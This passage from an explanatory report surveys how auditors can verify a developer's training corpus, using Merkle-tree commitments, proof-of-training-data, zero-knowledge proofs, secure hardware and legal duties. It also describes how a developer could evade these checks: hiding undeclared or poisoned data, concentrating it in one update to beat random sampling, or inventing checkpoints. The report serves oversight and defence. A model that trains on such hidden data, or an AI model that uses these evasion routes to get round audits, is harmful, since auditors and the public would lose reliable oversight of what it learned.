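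Before sharing a proxy, a developer could delete any long passages that also appear in the real corpus, though paraphrases would remain. The developer would also have to check its data licenses, since suppliers may forbid sharing anything derived from their data. Until the law is clearer, giving the proxy to named auditors under a confidentiality agreement would be safer than publishing it. Releasing only statistics from a validation server would be safer still.

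Open corpora can also have copyright problems. Kandpal and colleagues report that copyright complaints led to takedowns of the Pile, the dataset used to train GPT-J. An auditor who relies on an open corpus should record which version they used, because other researchers may later be unable to get it and repeat the work.

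## How can an auditor tell that the corpus shown is the one used?

An auditor can be fairly confident that the corpus shown is the one used if the developer published a fingerprint of it before training and kept enough records for someone to repeat parts of the training. Even then, a developer might be able to hide a few hundred extra documents. If the model is already trained, the auditor depends mostly on surviving records and on the legal risks of lying.

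An auditor needs evidence that the files in a data enclave went into a particular training run, and that this run produced the model the public uses. Without it, a developer could train a model on forum posts that teach deception, then delete the posts from its files before opening the enclave. The auditor would search every file and accurately report finding no such posts, even though the model had learned from them. The developer could also leave out a whole dataset or show the corpus of a later model.

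### Committing to a corpus

A commitment is a short published value that fixes a larger piece of data without revealing it. The simplest commitment is a cryptographic hash of the whole corpus, typically 32 bytes long. An auditor in an enclave could recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. At one gigabyte per second, hashing 40 terabytes of text would take about 11 hours. If the hashes match, the files are the ones the developer had when it published the commitment.

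With a single hash, however, nobody can check one document without having the entire corpus. A Merkle tree solves this problem.

1. A program hashes every document.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. It repeats step 2 until only one hash is left. The developer publishes this hash, called the root.

For four documents A, B, C and D, with H as the hash function,

root = H( H(H(A), H(B)), H(H(C), H(D)) )

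To prove that C is in the corpus, the developer gives the auditor C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, joins the result with the hash of D, and hashes the pair. The auditor then joins this new hash with the combined hash of A and B and hashes again. If the result equals the published root, C was in the corpus. This proof uses two hashes from the developer, and each doubling of the corpus adds one more. A corpus of a billion documents takes 30 hashes (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion), which total 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

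Someone could try to identify a short document by hashing guesses and comparing the results. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each document before hashing it.

A Merkle proof shows that a document is in the committed corpus, but it does not show that the developer trained on that document or used no data outside the corpus. A developer could commit to a clean corpus, train on that corpus plus a second one, and still pass every check. If the tree's hashes are sorted, the developer can also prove that an exact document is missing from the corpus by showing the two neighboring hashes between which its hash would fall. This does not rule out near-copies, because even one extra space changes the hash completely.

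The date of the commitment matters too, since a developer that commits after training could have altered the corpus first. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) therefore proposes that, before training starts, developers publish a commitment to the corpus, the model's starting parameters and a description of the training procedure. For reinforcement learning, the developer would also have to commit to the model's answers as it generates them.

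### Repeating parts of the training

An auditor can check whether a model was trained on a given corpus by repeating some of the training and seeing whether the result is the same. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this verification problem "Proof-of-Training-Data". In their method, the developer gives the auditor the data in the order it was used, the training code and settings, and copies of the model saved at regular intervals (checkpoints).

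1. Before training, the developer calculates a random seed from the hashes of all the documents and a number r of its choice: seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r). The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one document changes both, so the developer can't easily work backward from a finished model to a fake corpus that would produce it.
2. The developer trains the model and saves the checkpoints.
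3. The auditor runs a quick test on each segment of training between two checkpoints. Models predict text unusually well just after training on it, so the loss on a segment's documents should drop most at the next checkpoint.
4. The auditor retrains the model on segments that look suspicious, and on some random ones, and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

Processors round numbers in slightly different ways, so the retrained parameters never match exactly. The auditor measures the difference relative to how far the parameters moved during the segment:

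error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W is the developer's checkpoint at the end, and Ŵ is the auditor's version of W. A large error means the developer's account of the segment is wrong.

Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and on checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion. The quick tests used 1% of the data and would add about 1.3% to the cost of training, not counting any retraining. The table shows the kinds of cheating they tried.

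| What the developer does | How the auditor can detect it |
|---|---|
| Joins the records of two training runs to hide data used in the second | The parameters jump at the join, and the model shows no memory of earlier data |
| Invents checkpoints in between to smooth out the jump | The invented checkpoints show no memory of the data just before them |
| Claims to have used data that it skipped | Too few of the documents show the expected drop in loss |
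| Trains on extra data without declaring it | The parameters move further than usual, and retraining gives a different result |

Extra data is the hardest to detect. The quick test cannot find it, because the auditor does not know which text to test. In experiments, Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one of 18 segments, either 50% more web text or 5% of computer code. Both additions made the parameters move noticeably further. But they say that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection, so their method can't yet catch copyright violations or hidden flaws. It could also miss the 250 poisoned documents in the experiment described earlier. The method does not work for reinforcement learning, because the data does not exist before training starts.

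*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that keeps a signed record of every update to the model. Each entry contains hashes of the data used and a compact fingerprint of the parameters before and after the update. During training, a program repeats a random 1% of the updates to check them. Outsiders can use the record to find out whether a given text was in the training data. The system made training at most 19% slower for a model with 2 billion parameters.

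If undeclared data affects k updates and the program checks 1% of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − 0.99ᵏ

The chance of detection would be about 92% if a developer spread 250 poisoned documents over 250 updates, but 1% if it put them all in one update. Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly in their experiments, so their high detection rates may not apply to a developer that concentrates it. The fast version of their system also runs on the developer's own machines, and they assume the developer cannot tamper with the program that signs the record.

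### Proofs that reveal neither the data nor the model

Choi and colleagues' method requires the developer to show the auditor its data, parameters and code. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers used. The developer turns the calculation into a very large set of equations, and the auditor checks them at random points, which catches a false result almost every time.

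Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, used these proofs to build an audit system called ZKAUDIT.

1. The developer publishes commitments to its dataset and to the trained model's parameters.
2. It publishes a proof that training on the committed data produced those parameters.
3. The auditor sends a question as a program, for example one that checks whether any training image closely resembles a copyrighted picture.
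4. The developer runs the program and returns the answer, with a proof that the program ran on the committed data.

With step 4, the auditor would no longer have to trust the developer's answers to remote queries. A copyright check on a dataset of 1,020 flower photographs cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. At that price, checking a billion items would cost more than $100 million, although the cost for text would be different. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that their system does not protect against poisoned data. The system would prove only that the developer trained on the committed data, so someone would still have to search that data for poison.

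The largest model in these training proofs has 13 billion parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved steps of LoRA, a type of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each proof takes two to four minutes on one GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the training step. A fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would therefore need two to four weeks of proving. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues could not give a model size for that result.

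Proofs of training that updates every parameter have covered much smaller models. An announcement of a system called zkDL (International Association for Cryptologic Research [IACR], 2023) gave a figure of 200 million parameters, but Liu and Sharma cite only 10 million for the 2025 version.

Proofs of training are far from practical for pretraining a commercial model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who cite this estimate, argue that developers could avoid most of the cost by proving randomly chosen parts of the calculation. They estimate that their design, which nobody has built yet, would add 2–10% to the cost of training and that a working version is about three years away. The design does not cover reinforcement learning or models that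 use only some of their parameters for each token, as many leading models do.

A proof about the finished model takes less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. Proving the main calculations for a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds. An auditor could use the result for a membership inference test without seeing the model's parameters or trusting the developer's figures. But the proof does not cover training, so it cannot show which corpus the developer used.

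### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it ran. To produce this proof, called attestation, the processor hashes the program and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program they approved. An auditor could use attestation in a developer-run data enclave to confirm that a search program ran as written, on files that match the published root.

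*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that running all of a model's training in this protected hardware is usually impractical, because most such hardware is in CPUs rather than GPUs. Jin, Zhang and colleagues found in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) that training a small image model this way was about 31 times slower. Their system, AFTUNE, trains on ordinary hardware and uses the protected hardware only for checks. They designed it for customers who send data to a company to fine-tune one of its models.

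1. The company divides the training into blocks. Each block covers a few layers of the model for a few training steps.
2. It stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer.
3. After training, the customer chooses some blocks at random.
4. The protected hardware recalculates those blocks and tells the customer whether the results match.

The customer never sees the model's parameters. The record-keeping added 11–28% to the training time of a 14-billion-parameter model and 18–36% to that of an 8-billion-parameter model. If a company tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, a customer who checked ten at random would have about a 65% chance of catching it.

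Storage would be a problem for a whole corpus. The larger model needed at least 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a billion examples would need about 87,000 terabytes, so the method suits fine-tuning much better than pretraining.

AFTUNE also assumes that the customer supplies the data. The customer knows what the training examples should be, so they can detect a swap. When a developer trains on its own corpus, the auditor has nothing to compare the examples with. The checks could show that the training matched the developer's records, but those records might describe a corpus the auditor has never seen. To prevent this, the developer would have to publish a Merkle root of the corpus before training. The protected hardware would check that the training examples belong to that root, and the auditor would search files with the same root.

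AFTUNE starts from a base model whose hash the company has published, but it does not check how the company trained that model. The company could therefore pass every check on its fine-tuning data even if it had pretrained the base model on undisclosed data.

Secure hardware also has weaknesses, and Jin and colleagues do not cover attacks on it. *OVIG* (2026) calls attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary" because of flaws in processors and in the computers around them. Attackers can sometimes infer secrets from how long a calculation takes or how it uses memory. Someone with physical access can interfere with the connection between the processor and its memory, and anyone who obtained the signing key could forge attestations. Physical attacks are a particular concern in an audit because the developer may own the machines.

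Evidence from outside the developer's control would help. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that without it, a developer could invent a consistent set of records for training that never happened. They suggest that auditors install their own network taps to record hashes of the data that passes between the developer's machines. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies mainly on network taps. The taps would not record data that moves between the processors inside a single machine.

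### What the law adds when there is no proof

A developer that didn't commit to its corpus before training can still commit to the corpus it holds today, which would expose any later changes but not earlier ones. If it also saved its checkpoints and the order of its data, an auditor could run some of the tests that Choi and colleagues ran on the Pythia models. Without a seed derived from the data, though, the developer could more easily invent a false training history. Legal duties can provide other evidence.

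The technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires describes the corpus but does not include it. Developers based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. The AI Office can order companies to keep more records for some systems, but the order cannot recover records already lost. The erased search results in the OpenAI case show how easily files can disappear.

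Records that different people made at the time are hard to falsify consistently. An auditor could compare a developer's list of datasets with purchase contracts, storage logs and computing bills. For example, by the rule used earlier to estimate computing costs, training a 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens should take about 730,000 GPU-hours. If the bills showed twice as many, the auditor could ask about the rest, which might have gone to failed runs or to training on a dataset missing from the list. This comparison could reveal a large omission but not one of a few hundred documents.

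**Penalties for misleading answers.** A developer that gives the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about a general-purpose model risks a fine under the AI Act. An auditor working with the Commission should therefore suggest questions that are hard to evade, such as "List every dataset used at each stage of training, including any you have since deleted." A researcher with only a voluntary agreement could ask for a contractual guarantee that the corpus is complete, with a fixed payment if it is not. Either penalty deters lying only if the developer thinks it might be caught.

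A sworn statement makes a named person responsible for what a company says. In the United States, perjury carries up to five years in prison, so an engineer has good reason to check the files before swearing that they are complete. But the engineer can swear only to what they know or believe. Someone who managed the web data may never have heard of a dataset that another team added during fine-tuning. The auditor should ask for statements from people responsible for each stage of training, and for a chance to question them, as the publishers suing OpenAI questioned one of its employees.

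**Whistleblowers.** An employee may know about a missing dataset that the auditor could not discover by searching the files provided. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. California's SB 53 may not protect someone who reports an incomplete corpus unless the missing data creates a serious danger. An audit agreement could also let staff speak to the auditor in confidence and release them from any confidentiality obligation that would prevent it. If nobody comes forward, that is only weak evidence that the corpus is complete, since few people may know what is missing and those who do may fear for their jobs.
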